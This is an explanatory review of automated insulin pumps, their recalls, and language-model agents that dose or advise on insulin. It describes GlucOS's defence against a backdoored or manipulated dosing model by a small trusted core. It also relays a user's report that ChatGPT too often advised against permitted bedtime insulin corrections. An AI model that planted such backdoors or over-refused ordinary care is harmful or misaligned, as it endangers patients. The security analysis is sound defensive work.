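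Suppose someone programmed 1 unit of insulin an hour two years ago, but has lost weight and now needs 0.7. The Tandem pump would go back to 1 unit, while the Omnipod 5 would give about 0.7. If they now needed 1.3 units instead, both would give 1. The Omnipod's rule is more cautious because it errs towards too little insulin. Tandem's rule is simpler, but it relies on users to update settings that automation gives them little reason to check. In any of these modes, the pump can't stop insulin for low glucose while it has no readings.

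The return to automatic control can also go wrong. In February 2025 Tandem recalled version 7.9 of its pump software. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap in the sensor data, the software estimated the trend across the gap incorrectly, and the pump could give too much or too little insulin. The FDA's record for the Mobi, Tandem's smaller pump, lists 85 units. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately, which left the pump in its fallback mode.

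### GlucOS: a small core that distrusts the rest

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental insulin system that the researchers designed on the assumption that its dosing model might be faulty or malicious. An attacker could hide harmful instructions in a model that users download, or manipulate a model that hasn't been tampered with by serving the user a meal with a carefully calculated amount of carbohydrate. Few security flaws in insulin systems have been published so far, but the researchers argue that designers shouldn't wait for more, because a successful attack could kill the user.

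GlucOS runs as an iPhone app with a Dexcom sensor and an Omnipod DASH pump. Its central part, the BioKernel, has about 5,100 lines of code and controls everything that reaches the pump. The dosing model is separate, so users can replace it without changing the BioKernel. Venugopalan and colleagues counted 1,192 lines of code, 63 inputs and settings and 90 branches in the main dosing function of OpenAPS, though the idea behind it may be simple. Their own version has 25 lines, which makes it much easier to check.

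Every five minutes, two models separately calculate an insulin rate for the next half hour. One is a neural network designed to anticipate meals, and the other is a simple PID controller that responds only to what the sensor and pump have already recorded. The core adds up how far the network has departed from the PID controller over the past three hours. If the total is within the limit, the pump follows the network. Otherwise the core adjusts the network's dose to stay within the limit.

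The limit rests on the idea that all correct algorithms give about the same amount of insulin in the long run, because food and the body's own glucose production largely determine how much a person needs. A better algorithm mostly improves the timing. The network may therefore give up to three hours of background insulin in advance:

extra insulin over the last 3 hours ≤ 3 × hourly background need

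If the expected meal never comes, the pump can give less over the next three hours while the body uses up the surplus.

That can still cause low blood glucose. Suppose someone needs 1 unit an hour, and a faulty network gives the whole allowance of 3 units at once. The pump then gives nothing for three hours. If each dose wears off at a constant rate over four hours, about 1.1 units more than the person needs will act during that time. At 50 mg/dL per unit, their glucose would fall from 110 to about 54 before recovering. They would need sugar, but a model with no dose limit could lower their glucose much further.

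The limit also helps against the slow overdose described earlier, but only if the sensor registers the fall in glucose. An extra 0.6 units an hour would at first use only 1.8 of the 3 units, so the core would allow it. As glucose fell, the simple model would calculate a lower dose, the difference between the two models would grow, and the core would start to cut the doses.

### Checking the pump's orders and the body's response

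A second check covers the pump driver, the software that translates a dose into messages for the pump. A bug in its 14,500 lines of code could send a 3-unit order twice and deliver 6 units. The core compares each outgoing insulin message with the order it gave. If the two don't match, the core rejects further commands and hands control to the user. If the driver fails to send an order to cancel insulin, the core sends the cancellation itself.

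The researchers tested this by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver to add, drop and change orders. The core detected every change, and it raised no false alarms when one person used the normal driver for a week.

The third check, which the researchers call a biological invariant, compares the change in glucose with the change the software calculates from recent insulin. If glucose is falling faster than expected, the person may be exercising, or the pump may be delivering insulin straight into a vein. For small differences, the core raises the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL. If the difference reaches 30 mg/dL an hour, the core stops insulin. If this lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing.

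Over 90 days, this check was active 9.0% of the time for the one person using the full system. No episode lasted longer than 65 minutes, so the core never switched him to manual dosing. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise had caused all five episodes that lasted at least half an hour.

### What the proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a stated condition for every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the cases someone tried. Venugopalan and colleagues rewrote the insulin delivery code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved properties of its key functions. They found nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings, but interacted with the algorithms in subtle ways.

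Dafny can't produce code in Swift, the language of the app, so the researchers translated the corrected code back by hand, almost line by line, and tested each function. The proof covers only the Dafny version, so a translation error could still affect the app.

The proof also treats true glucose as a separate quantity that the running app can never access. This lets the researchers reason about the wearer's body as well as the sensor reading. They proved that the biological invariant holds if the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds, but the proof doesn't cover larger errors. The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor, the pump hardware or the phone's operating system. GlucOS protects against tampering with the dosing software, but false readings would cause errors in both of its models.

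### Simulated attacks and seven people

The team tested the dosing limit on 21 virtual patients in a simulator, using a malicious model they built to give ten times the neural network's dose. Without the limit, average time in range fell from 88.44% to zero, and the patients spent all their time with low glucose. With the limit, they spent 78.22% of the time in range.

That is a large improvement. The researchers aimed to keep time in low glucose below 4%, but they report time in range, which doesn't show how much of the remaining 22% was low and how much was high. They also tested only extreme attacks, and a model that overdosed slightly might be harder to contain.

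The limit also restricts a model that works properly. The average times in range show how much of the network's benefit remained.

| Virtual patients | Simple model | Network without the limit | Network with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

Adults and children kept most of the benefit, but adolescents lost nearly all of it. A tighter limit would protect better against a bad model but reduce the benefit of a good one.

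Seven people used GlucOS, but it controlled insulin for only one. His glucose was in range 96.3% of the time with the simple model and 97.2% during a week with the network. His time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67% to zero. During that week, the pump followed the simple model 27.1% of the time and the network 39.9%, and the two agreed the rest of the time. This shows that the system can work in daily life, but one week of data from one person whose glucose was already well controlled isn't enough to show that the network helped or that the system is safe for others.

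The other six were students who used only the app's alerts. The app fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if it predicts low glucose within 15 minutes. Over two months, the students' average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or by about 16 minutes a day. All six improved, although they already had ordinary sensor alarms. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students being more attentive while taking part.

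One participant received no alerts on a canoeing trip because the alert app needed an internet connection. The researchers moved the alerts into the core so they would work offline. This enlarged the core, which they aimed to keep as small as possible, but it was probably the right choice because a warning is only useful if it reaches the person.

### Stopping when nothing is wrong

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps that could falsely report a blockage. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report on the announcement, the pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The company recommended removing some pumps from use and sent new instructions for the rest. Recall Atlas' *Tandem Mobi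 Insulin Pump recall (Nov 2026)* (2026), a copy of the FDA's record, lists the pumps as distributed worldwide.

The Veo's automatic stop ended after two hours even if the wearer slept through it, but the Mobi's stop has no such limit. Waiting for a person makes sense when the tubing really is blocked, because the pump can't clear it, and insulin trapped behind the blockage may come out all at once when it clears. But if the alarm is false, the stop itself interrupts insulin delivery, which is the problem the alarm is meant to prevent. Repeated false alarms also make the user more likely to respond slowly to one of them.

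An earlier Mobi recall involved a self-test in which the pump's software monitors the current through the motor that vibrates to alert the user. Some versions of the software could wrongly detect a motor fault, which shut down the whole pump and cut its connection to the sensor and the phone app. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) lists four serious injuries and no deaths as of 4 November 2025. Tandem corrected the problem with a software update.

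Continuing the programmed basal insulin while sounding an alarm might have been safer than shutting the pump down, because a sleeping user would still have received some insulin. Stopping a pump that can't warn its user about other faults makes some sense, but the Mobi also has audible alerts, and a working pump is still very useful without a vibration motor.

### When insulin leaks

In the Omnipod recalls of 2026, the pumps kept running but some of the insulin didn't reach the body. An Omnipod is a small disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin. On 12 March its maker, Insulet, told customers that certain Omnipod 5 pods might have a small tear in their internal tubing that could let insulin leak inside the pod. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026), the leak sometimes triggers a hazard alarm, but not always. Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by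 17 April.

A second recall, on 26 May, concerned a different tear, in the part of the cannula just above the skin. The cannula is the thin tube that carries insulin into the body. Insulin could leak outside the pod, where the user might notice wetness or the smell of insulin. The recall covered certain lots of the Omnipod 5 and of two older products, the DASH and the Eros. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice for these pods lists 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May.

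A blockage detector is badly suited to finding such leaks because insulin escapes easily from a torn tube, whereas a blockage makes it harder to push out. The pump also counts leaked insulin as delivered, which corrupts the safety layer's other main source of information. If the pump records a 2-unit correction but half of it leaks, then an hour later, with a four-hour action time, the software would calculate 1.5 units on board when the true amount is 0.75. It would then subtract too much from the next dose, although the person already has too little insulin.

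Glucose that stays high when it should be falling can be a sign of an insulin leak, but an unusually large meal or an infection can produce the same pattern. On the Omnipod 5, it can trigger an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert, which advises the user to troubleshoot, but the FDA warns people not to rely on alerts alone. GlucOS similarly compares expected and actual glucose, but it stops insulin only when glucose falls too fast. If it also stopped insulin when glucose failed to fall, it would make a leak worse.

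Replacing the pod should solve the problem, but the next one may have the same fault because all the pods in a box come from one lot, as the FDA points out in the second notice. The risk of too little insulin increases when someone uses several affected pods in a row. Someone who replaces the pod as the alert advises could still spend another three days on a leaking one.

### How common were the injuries?

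There were 1,248 reports for the Mobi's false blockage alarms and 476 for the Omnipod 5, but these counts don't show which is more dangerous without knowing how many people used the affected devices and for how long. Tandem's chief executive, John Sheridan, told investors that half a million people use the company's technology, according to NewsBreak's *Tandem Diabetes Care Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). That figure covers all Tandem's products, so the resulting rate of one report per 400 people almost certainly understates the rate among Mobi users. If 50,000 people used affected pumps, there would be one report for every 40 people, and if 200,000 did, one for every 160.

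Knowing how many devices a recall covers may not be enough to judge the risk, which also depends on how long people use each device. MedTech Dive reports that the second Omnipod recall covered 7 million pods, which gives one serious injury per 290,000 pods. But a pod lasts only about three days. If people had worn all 7 million for that long, they would have accumulated about 57,500 years of use, or one injury per 2,400 years. For the Mobi's vibration-motor recall, Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* gives a total of more than 17,700 pumps, or about one injury per 4,400 pumps. People keep those pumps for years, so this rate can't be compared directly with the rate per pod.

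Reports also depend on whether people know what to look for. When Insulet announced the first Omnipod recall in March, it had received 18 reports of serious adverse events, according to MedTech Dive. By 17 April there were 476. By then, Insulet had also added more lots to the recall and told customers that the leak might be undetectable. New injuries probably explain some of the increase, but some people may have realised only then that a faulty pod could explain an earlier hospital stay. A low count at the start of a recall is therefore weak evidence that the fault is rare.

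## Language-model agents that act on readings

The controllers described so far take in numbers and output a dose of insulin. A language-model agent can also take in a message such as "I skipped lunch", and it can choose among actions as different as withholding insulin, asking for a finger-prick test and cancelling a food delivery.

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. The developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a purpose and required inputs. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, a program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

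### From a reading to a cancelled pizza

Beck_Moulton, in *From Blood Sugar Spikes to Automatic Order Interventions*, shows programmers how to build an agent that can cancel food deliveries. The agent runs on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and has one tool that fetches the latest glucose reading and another that cancels an order or removes its high-carbohydrate items. Its standing instructions require it to check for food orders and "suggest or execute" cancellations when glucose is above 180 mg/dL and rising.

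In the example, a user writes that their sugar is spiking and they have just ordered a pizza. They give the order number and ask the agent to handle it. The model calls the glucose tool, which returns 185 mg/dL and rising fast. It then calls the order tool with the order number, the action "cancel" and a reason, and the tool returns confirmation that the cancellation succeeded.

The tutorial presents a demonstration, not a deployed product. Its order tool returns a sentence saying the pizza would still arrive, but doesn't contact any delivery service. The glucose reading of 185 is a fixed number in the code. The tutorial's diagram begins with a sensor detecting high glucose, but the code does nothing until the user asks for help.

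Its design still shows some problems that a real version would have. The words "suggest or execute" let the model choose how much to automate. In the MiniMed 670G, engineers decided in advance that the pump could change basal insulin by itself but needed the user's approval for a bolus. In this design, the same reading could lead to a suggestion one evening and a cancellation the next. A developer could prevent this by making the order tool wait for the user to confirm, whatever the model outputs.

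The agent also has no data on the user's insulin doses. Suppose the user has already taken 5 units for the pizza, and each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Without the pizza, that insulin could lower their glucose by 250 mg/dL, which is more than their current reading of 185 mg/dL. Canceling the pizza could therefore be far more dangerous than eating it, even if the user had agreed to let software cancel their dinner.

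A second tutorial, *Your CGM Should Order Your Lunch* by wellallyTech, describes an agent that orders food instead. In its diagram, the agent checks the sensor, finds a suitable meal when glucose is too high or too low, and orders it only if the user approves.

The code does much less. It starts with another fixed reading of 185 mg/dL. If the reading is above 160 or below 70, the program sends it to GPT-4o and instructs the model to suggest a low-glycaemic meal (one that raises glucose slowly). The model can request a search of delivery menus, but the program never carries it out. The program then goes back to the sensor. It has no approval or ordering step. The author suggests requiring a thumbprint before payment as a future improvement.

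Sending high and low glucose readings to the same prompt is a serious mistake. Someone with a glucose of 60 mg/dL needs fast carbohydrate, such as juice or glucose tablets, within minutes. A low-glycaemic meal is the wrong food and would come too late. If glucose is 65 mg/dL and keeps falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, it will be 35 after half an hour, when the meal might arrive.

GPT-4o receives the reading, so it might recommend juice anyway, but the user's safety would then depend on the model disregarding its instructions. A separate branch of ordinary code that told anyone with a reading below 70 to take sugar would be simpler and much more reliable.

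### An agent in control of a pump

In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of insulin pumps worn by simulated patients. The agent receives the sensor readings, the pump's records and alarms, and an estimate of the insulin still active in the body. It can give a bolus, temporarily change the basal rate, suspend the pump or replace the infusion set, which carries insulin from the pump into the body. It can also request a finger-prick test, give the patient carbohydrate or wait.

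Each decision produces one action and a written reason for it. The agent also keeps notes on how the patient has responded to food, exercise and insulin. In the main test, it made a decision every hour and up to six more a day in response to events such as alarms.

The simulator calculates both the patient's true glucose and the reading an imperfect sensor would give. The agent receives only the sensor reading, but the researchers use the true values to score the results. This avoids a weakness of many human trials, in which the same sensor guides the insulin and measures the results.

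The researchers wrote 32 deliberately difficult scenarios and applied each to between four and eight patients, producing 212 three-day tasks. In one scenario, the patient takes insulin for a meal, cancels the meal and then exercises. Others involve drifting sensors, leaking infusion sites or recovery from an illness. In the main test, nobody told the agent about meals or exercise, so it worked much like a fully closed loop.

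The score combines three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose score + 0.15 × stability score

The low-glucose score is 100 if the patient spends no time below 70 mg/dL and falls to zero if they spend 15% of the time there. The stability score falls as glucose varies more. Time in range here means time between 72 and 144 mg/dL, a much narrower band than the usual 70 to 180.

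| Controller | Time between decisions | Overall score | Time at 72–144 mg/dL | Low-glucose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 minutes | 73.5 | 54.6% | 97.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 minutes | 71.2 | 51.6% | 96.5 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 minutes | 70.6 | 49.1% | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 minutes | 68.6 | 45.0% | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 minutes | 67.2 | 43.6% | 96.7 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 minutes | 66.3 | 41.0% | 96.8 |
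| Preset basal and calculated boluses, with extra rules | 15 minutes | 63.6 | 38.4% | 95.0 |
| Preset basal and calculated boluses | 15 minutes | 61.2 | 33.8% | 94.5 |

Claude kept glucose in the narrow band for about 43 more minutes a day than OpenAPS did. The other four models scored lower than OpenAPS, which uses a far simpler calculation. They avoided lows slightly better than OpenAPS, so they scored lower mainly because they left glucose too high. The two simplest controllers had little chance of scoring well in this test, because they can only give a meal bolus when someone reports a meal.

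### Was it a fair comparison?

OpenAPS normally recalculates every five minutes, but the researchers ran it every 15. Its score fell steadily when they tested it at longer intervals.

| Time between OpenAPS decisions | Score |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 71.2 |
| 30 minutes | 68.4 |
| 60 minutes | 63.2 |
| 120 minutes | 59.5 |
| 240 minutes | 56.8 |

Shortening OpenAPS's decision interval from 30 minutes to 15 raised its score by 2.8 points. If shortening it to five minutes added as much again, OpenAPS would score 74.0 and overtake Claude. Claude beat OpenAPS by more than ten points when both made a decision every hour, but OpenAPS can make many more decisions at almost no cost.

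Li and colleagues ran a controller built on OpenAPS every five minutes in three cases. Claude, working without the controller, scored 1 to 9 points higher. But the controller seems to have adjusted only basal insulin, while Claude could also give boluses and carbohydrate. The researchers ran each combination once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

The narrow glucose band probably also favours the agents. A patient who stayed at 150 mg/dL all day would be in range 100% of the time by the usual clinical measure and 0% by this one. The researchers told the agents how the scoring worked and asked them to aim for about 90 to 108 mg/dL when that was safe. OpenAPS aims for a target in the patient's settings, so its score depends partly on how well that target suits the test. The results could differ with the usual range, which the researchers didn't use in their main experiments.

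The band also makes these figures look worse than the results of human trials, which count glucose between 144 and 180 as in range. Claude's 54.6% therefore isn't comparable with the 70% or more that many people achieve with automated pumps. The patients in this test also faced an unusual number of problems in three days.

One of the five models seems to have performed about as well as OpenAPS in a simulator, which is impressive for a general-purpose model that nobody trained to control insulin. The result doesn't show that a language model would control a real person's glucose better than OpenAPS, and the researchers say that differences between the simulator and real bodies limit how far their results apply to patients.

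### A hidden low and a missed leak

In one task, a nine-year-old girl takes insulin for breakfast, misses the meal and then exercises, while her glucose sensor reads far too high. On the first morning, Claude requested a finger-prick test, which showed 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94. Five minutes later, Claude gave her 12 grams of fast carbohydrate.

The next morning, the sensor showed about 91 mg/dL. Claude requested another test, citing the previous day's error in its written reason, and the result was 51 mg/dL. Claude gave her 15 grams of carbohydrate, and her glucose reached 86 within 15 minutes. On the third morning, Claude cut her basal insulin to 20% for two hours before the expected fall in glucose.

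Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL for about 50 minutes a day with Claude and more than two and a half hours a day with OpenAPS. An ordinary loop can't detect a steady bias in its only sensor, but Claude detected one by requesting an independent measurement, and it used the result again the next day. Claude still let her glucose fall to about 50 mg/dL twice, and a fixed rule requiring a morning finger-prick test might have caught both lows.

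Much of Claude's advantage in this case came from actions that OpenAPS's dosing formula can't take. In the simulator, the girl has her finger pricked or eats carbohydrate as soon as the agent requests either. At home, someone would have to notice the request and carry it out. If the girl was asleep, the agent would need to wake her or a parent.

In the second task, an adolescent girl's infusion site leaks repeatedly, and her sensor sometimes reads too high. During the first leak, only 15% of the insulin reached her body. Claude replaced the infusion set almost 13 hours after the leak began, and delivery returned to normal.

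The leak came back on the second and third days, but Claude didn't replace the set again. In its written reasons, Claude repeatedly blamed unreported food or a change in how much insulin she needed. It requested 60 boluses over the three days, and the pump delivered 59 of them. Fifty hours in, with the sensor reading at the top of its range, Claude gave another 2.5 units.

She spent 10.7% of the time in the narrow band, compared with 44.6% under OpenAPS. Claude scored 47.4 on the task, and 35 of those points came from avoiding low glucose, which is easy when most of the insulin leaks away. The score has no separate penalty for ketoacidosis, the main danger of a leak.

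Continuing to add insulin could also have caused dangerously low glucose. If the girl had replaced the infusion set herself, she would have started receiving in full the doses that Claude had chosen while most of the insulin was leaking. The agent had found the right explanation once, but nothing made it check that explanation again. A simple rule could help by making the agent stop adding insulin after several corrections fail to lower glucose and tell the user to check the infusion site. The Omnipod 5 already has an alert for glucose that stays high despite extra insulin.

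### What the agent gains from being told

Li and colleagues also tested how much the agent's performance depended on information from the patient. They used two cases, one with a leaking infusion site and one with exercise, in which Claude made a decision every hour.

| Information available to Claude | Score with leak | Score with exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Device readings and its own records | 55.2 | 82.1 |
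| The same, plus the time and size of meals | 60.1 | 96.3 |
| The same, plus written messages | 98.4 | 97.9 |

The leak made little difference when Claude had the written messages. Deciding more often helped much less than the messages did. When Claude had only device data, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 points in the leak case and 3.7 in the exercise case.

This may be the best argument for using a language model. OpenAPS can't read a message about a wet infusion site and work out that the patient needs a new infusion set. But the messages in this test could describe events before they happened, and a real patient rarely knows that an infusion site is about to leak. The gain also depends on the patient writing to the agent, which brings back some of the work that a fully closed loop removes.

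The agent's notes also helped. Over six simulated weeks, Claude scored an average of 71.1 when the researchers erased its notes every night, 74.4 when they kept them, and 78.7 when Claude also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. None of the patients had any lows. Real routines may be less regular than simulated ones, which would make the previous day's notes less useful.

The researchers then combined the agent with the five-minute controller, which adjusted basal insulin between Claude's usual decisions. This raised the score by 4.6 and 2.5 points in two cases and made almost no difference in a third. The division of work is sensible because running a language model every five minutes is slow and expensive.

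However, the controller doesn't protect the patient from the agent, because a temporary basal rate set by the agent takes priority until it expires or the agent cancels it. In GlucOS, by contrast, a small, checked core can overrule the more complicated model. In the main DiabAgent test, the agent had no second controller, only the pump's own rules, such as those on dose size and the time between boluses. Li and colleagues accept that an agent that doses insulin needs dose limits, an estimate of insulin on board and monitoring for low glucose.

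### A model that explains its doses

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, describes a different design, called LLM-T1D. It starts with a conventional program that learns to dose insulin by reinforcement learning, earning points for good results in simulated patients. The points depend on a standard measure of risk, where *g* is glucose in mg/dL:

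risk = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln g)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The risk is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises in both directions. It is about 22 at both 50 and 250, so the formula assigns a fairly small drop the same risk as a large rise. At each five-minute step, the program earns 10 × (100 − risk) points, or loses 15,000 if glucose reaches 39 or lower. That penalty is about equal to the points the program would miss by spending six hours at 250 mg/dL instead of 112.

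Sarkar then turns the program's decisions into text examples. Each one describes a situation, such as a glucose of 195 mg/dL and rising rapidly with 2.5 units of insulin on board, and gives the dose the program chose. Sarkar trains two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to produce the same doses from the descriptions. Training one model to copy another is called distillation.

Before the pump delivers a dose, a safety layer limits insulin on board and blocks the dose if glucose is falling fast. Another check looks for contradictions between the language model's words and its dose, such as a large bolus alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly". If it finds one, the pump returns to a preset basal rate and alerts the user.

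The system's main appeal is that it explains its doses in plain language. The program it learned from supplied doses without reasons. The language model writes a plausible explanation alongside each dose, but that explanation may have little to do with how it chose the dose. Sarkar accepts that an explanation isn't evidence that a dose is safe, and the safety layer checks the dose regardless.

In a human evaluation of 100 scenarios, more than 90% of the explanations were consistent with the sensor data, although Sarkar doesn't say who judged them. One explanation rated "outstanding" justifies giving no insulin by citing a fast fall in glucose. The current reading is 165 mg/dL, and the previous readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. If the newest is listed first, as appears to be the case in another example, glucose was rising.

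Sarkar compares the models with simulated patients who follow ordinary insulin therapy, announce their meals and make realistic errors in counting carbohydrates. "Failure" means glucose fell below 40 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL.

| Simulated patients and controller | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, ordinary therapy | 69.8% | 0.35% |
| Adults, reinforcement-learning program | 69.1% | 2.79% |
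| Adults, Llama 3.1 | 73.5% | 1.60% |
| Adolescents, ordinary therapy | 70.2% | 0% |
| Adolescents, reinforcement-learning program | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Adolescents, Llama 3.1 | 64.3% | 1.48% |

Sarkar emphasises the adults' 73.5% time in range, which the model achieved without meal announcements. But the adults' failure rate was more than four times as high as with ordinary therapy, and the adolescents did worse on both measures. If the rate counts simulated days, as it seems to, 1.60% means almost six extreme events per person per year. Some of these may have been high glucose readings, but even one fall below 40 mg/dL could cause a seizure, and a few extra points of time in range wouldn't justify that risk.

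The source of the results is also unclear. A note under the results table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper by another research group. Sarkar describes running thousands of simulated days but doesn't make clear which figures came from those runs and which from the earlier paper. Sarkar also promises an analysis of how often the safety layer intervened but gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether it prevented many failures or hardly any. LLM-T1D is best treated as a design proposal, with no reliable evidence yet that it works.

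### Systems that leave the action to a person

Many health assistants use the same kinds of data but only answer questions or make recommendations. In *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026) built CGM-Agent to answer questions such as how someone's glucose on weekdays compares with weekends. The language model interprets the question and chooses a calculation, which ordinary software on the user's device carries out. The model receives only the result, not the full list of readings. This design protects the user's privacy and avoids relying on the model's arithmetic.

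Six models answered 4,180 questions about the glucose data of 19 people. The best models gave the right value for 94% of questions written from templates and 88% of those based on questions from real users. Many of the errors came from ambiguity. For example, "this afternoon" could start at noon or at one o'clock, which would change the answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the models tested, also marked the answers, which is a small conflict of interest.

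An error rate of 12% may be tolerable when someone asks about last week's readings, especially if the answer states which hours it covers, but it would be alarming in an agent that made 24 insulin decisions a day. Cui and colleagues deliberately left dosing suggestions out of CGM-Agent, which can also decline questions it can't answer from glucose data, such as whether splitting a bolus would reduce someone's insulin use.

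*From Prediction to Intervention* (Huang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a meal planner that recommends changes to a person's meals. A language model proposes new versions of a meal, and a separate program, trained on the person's past data, predicts how each version would affect their glucose. The language model first adjusts the portions, keeping total calories within 10% of the original meal. It replaces ingredients only if that isn't enough.

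In data from 16 people without diabetes or with prediabetes, the plans reduced the predicted rise in glucose after meals by about a third. The reduction was 13% in people with type 1 diabetes. But nobody ate the new meals. The same prediction program was used to guide the changes and measure the results, so the planner could score well by finding meals for which the prediction was wrong. The researchers repeated the test with a different program, but they seem to have used that one for both purposes too. They call the planner decision support and recommend that a person review its suggestions in any real use.

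GlycemicGPT, an open-source assistant still in early development, reads data from Dexcom sensors and Tandem pumps. Its developer, jlengelbrecht, says in *Show HN* that it summarises patterns and answers questions but doesn't deliver insulin or control the pump. Fixed code outside the language model generates the alerts for high and low glucose. This is a good choice because a low-glucose alarm doesn't require conversation and should still work when the model fails.

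People with diabetes who responded to the announcement were divided. One said that ChatGPT was too cautious and regularly advised against a correction dose of insulin at bedtime, even when skipping it left glucose above 140 mg/dL all night. Another worried that a false low value could lead someone to skip insulin and develop ketoacidosis. These are only anecdotes, but both describe errors that would leave someone with too little insulin.

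Tests that use only clean data can miss such problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, tested ways of grading a personal health agent's answers, including when its information about the user was wrong. Answers based on wrong information scored lower on their checklist of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria in over 93% of cases, but an earlier automated grader often missed the problem. A company that relied on the earlier grader might wrongly conclude that its assistant handled bad sensor data well.

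Commercial products also let people ask a language model about their glucose. Cui and colleagues name two, ChatCGM and Diabetes Cockpit, and note that the companies haven't disclosed how they evaluate these products. Twin Health sells a system for type 2 diabetes that combines a continuous glucose monitor, an activity tracker, a smart scale and a blood pressure meter with software that predicts how foods will affect each person's glucose. The app marks foods green, orange or red, and the user decides what to eat.

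The evidence for Twin Health's system is unusually strong for this field because it comes from a year-long randomised trial in people. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes in Patients*, 100 adults used the system and 50 received usual care. The main goal was an HbA1c below 6.5% without any glucose-lowering drug except metformin. In the Twin Health group, 71% achieved this, compared with 2.4% of the usual-care group.

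That gap exaggerates the difference in glucose control. Most participants had to stop taking drugs to meet the goal, and the programme helped them do so. Someone in usual care could have had excellent glucose control and still missed the goal because their doctor saw no reason to stop a drug that was working. The change in HbA1c is a fairer comparison. HbA1c fell by 1.3 percentage points in the Twin Health group and 0.3 with usual care, which is still a large benefit, especially as the Twin Health group also cut back on medication.

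The trial can't show how much of this came from the software, because human coaches also sent messages daily for the first ten days and then as needed, and held video calls throughout the year. Another trial suggests that software can replace at least some human coaching. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that an AI-powered app for adults with prediabetes reduced their risk of diabetes about as much as programmes led by people.

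Changing someone's medication is riskier than recommending a walk. In Twin Health's trial, licensed clinicians supervised medication changes, including decisions to stop a drug. About a quarter of the Twin Health group were taking insulin at the start and 13% at the end, so a mistaken recommendation to stop it could have done serious harm. In regular use, according to TechTarget, the company's care team works with the patient's own doctor when the treatment plan needs a major change.

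## Whether the person can override the system in time

Wearers can override an insulin pump by pausing it, switching it to manual mode, raising its glucose target for exercise or giving themselves an extra bolus. Some also enter food they haven't eaten so that the algorithm gives more insulin. To use these overrides well, wearers have to notice that something is wrong, understand it, be able to act and have enough time for the action to work.

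### What each pump allows

The 2026 guide from ADCES shows how much the choices differ between systems.

| System | Setting for exercise | Extra insulin at the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Target of 150 mg/dL, no automatic correction boluses | Only the dose the pump calculates |
| Omnipod 5 | Target of 150 mg/dL, about half the usual insulin | Yes, and the user can change the calculated dose |
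| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Range of 140–160 mg/dL | Yes, and the user can change the calculated dose |
| twiist | Any range within 87–250 mg/dL | Yes, and the user can change the calculated dose |
| iLet | None, but the user can pause insulin | No |

The first four also have a manual mode, in which the pump delivers a programmed basal rate and the user decides everything else.

The iLet gives its user much less control. It has no basal rates or carbohydrate ratios to program, no manual mode and no manual bolus. The user can announce meals, choose one of three glucose targets, and pause insulin for a set time if they think the iLet is giving too much. If they think it is giving too little, they can lower the target from 120 to 110 mg/dL, but this adds only 0.2 units if each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL. Otherwise they have to take off the pump and inject insulin.

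A pump with fewer settings gives its user less to get wrong, and the iLet's 11-point gain in time in range was about as large as the gains from more adjustable systems. But the user has few options when the sensor fails. The iLet prompts the user for finger-prick readings and continues dosing from those, but it stops delivering insulin after 72 hours without a sensor, so ADCES calls a backup plan vital.

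### Meals that nobody eats

A person who wants more insulin than the pump will give can enter a meal they won't eat. If they need one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, they can enter 20 grams to request 2 units, enough to lower their glucose by 100 mg/dL. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Nefs, 2022) suggests that such tricks may be more common than clinicians realise, because many users hesitate to mention them.

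A false carbohydrate entry can affect later doses. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a woman using the Android insulin-dosing system AAPS describes adding "fake carbs" when changes to her settings don't work. The software then predicts that food will raise her glucose and gives more insulin. If her need for insulin falls in the meantime, the forecast will be too high and the software may be slow to reduce her dose.

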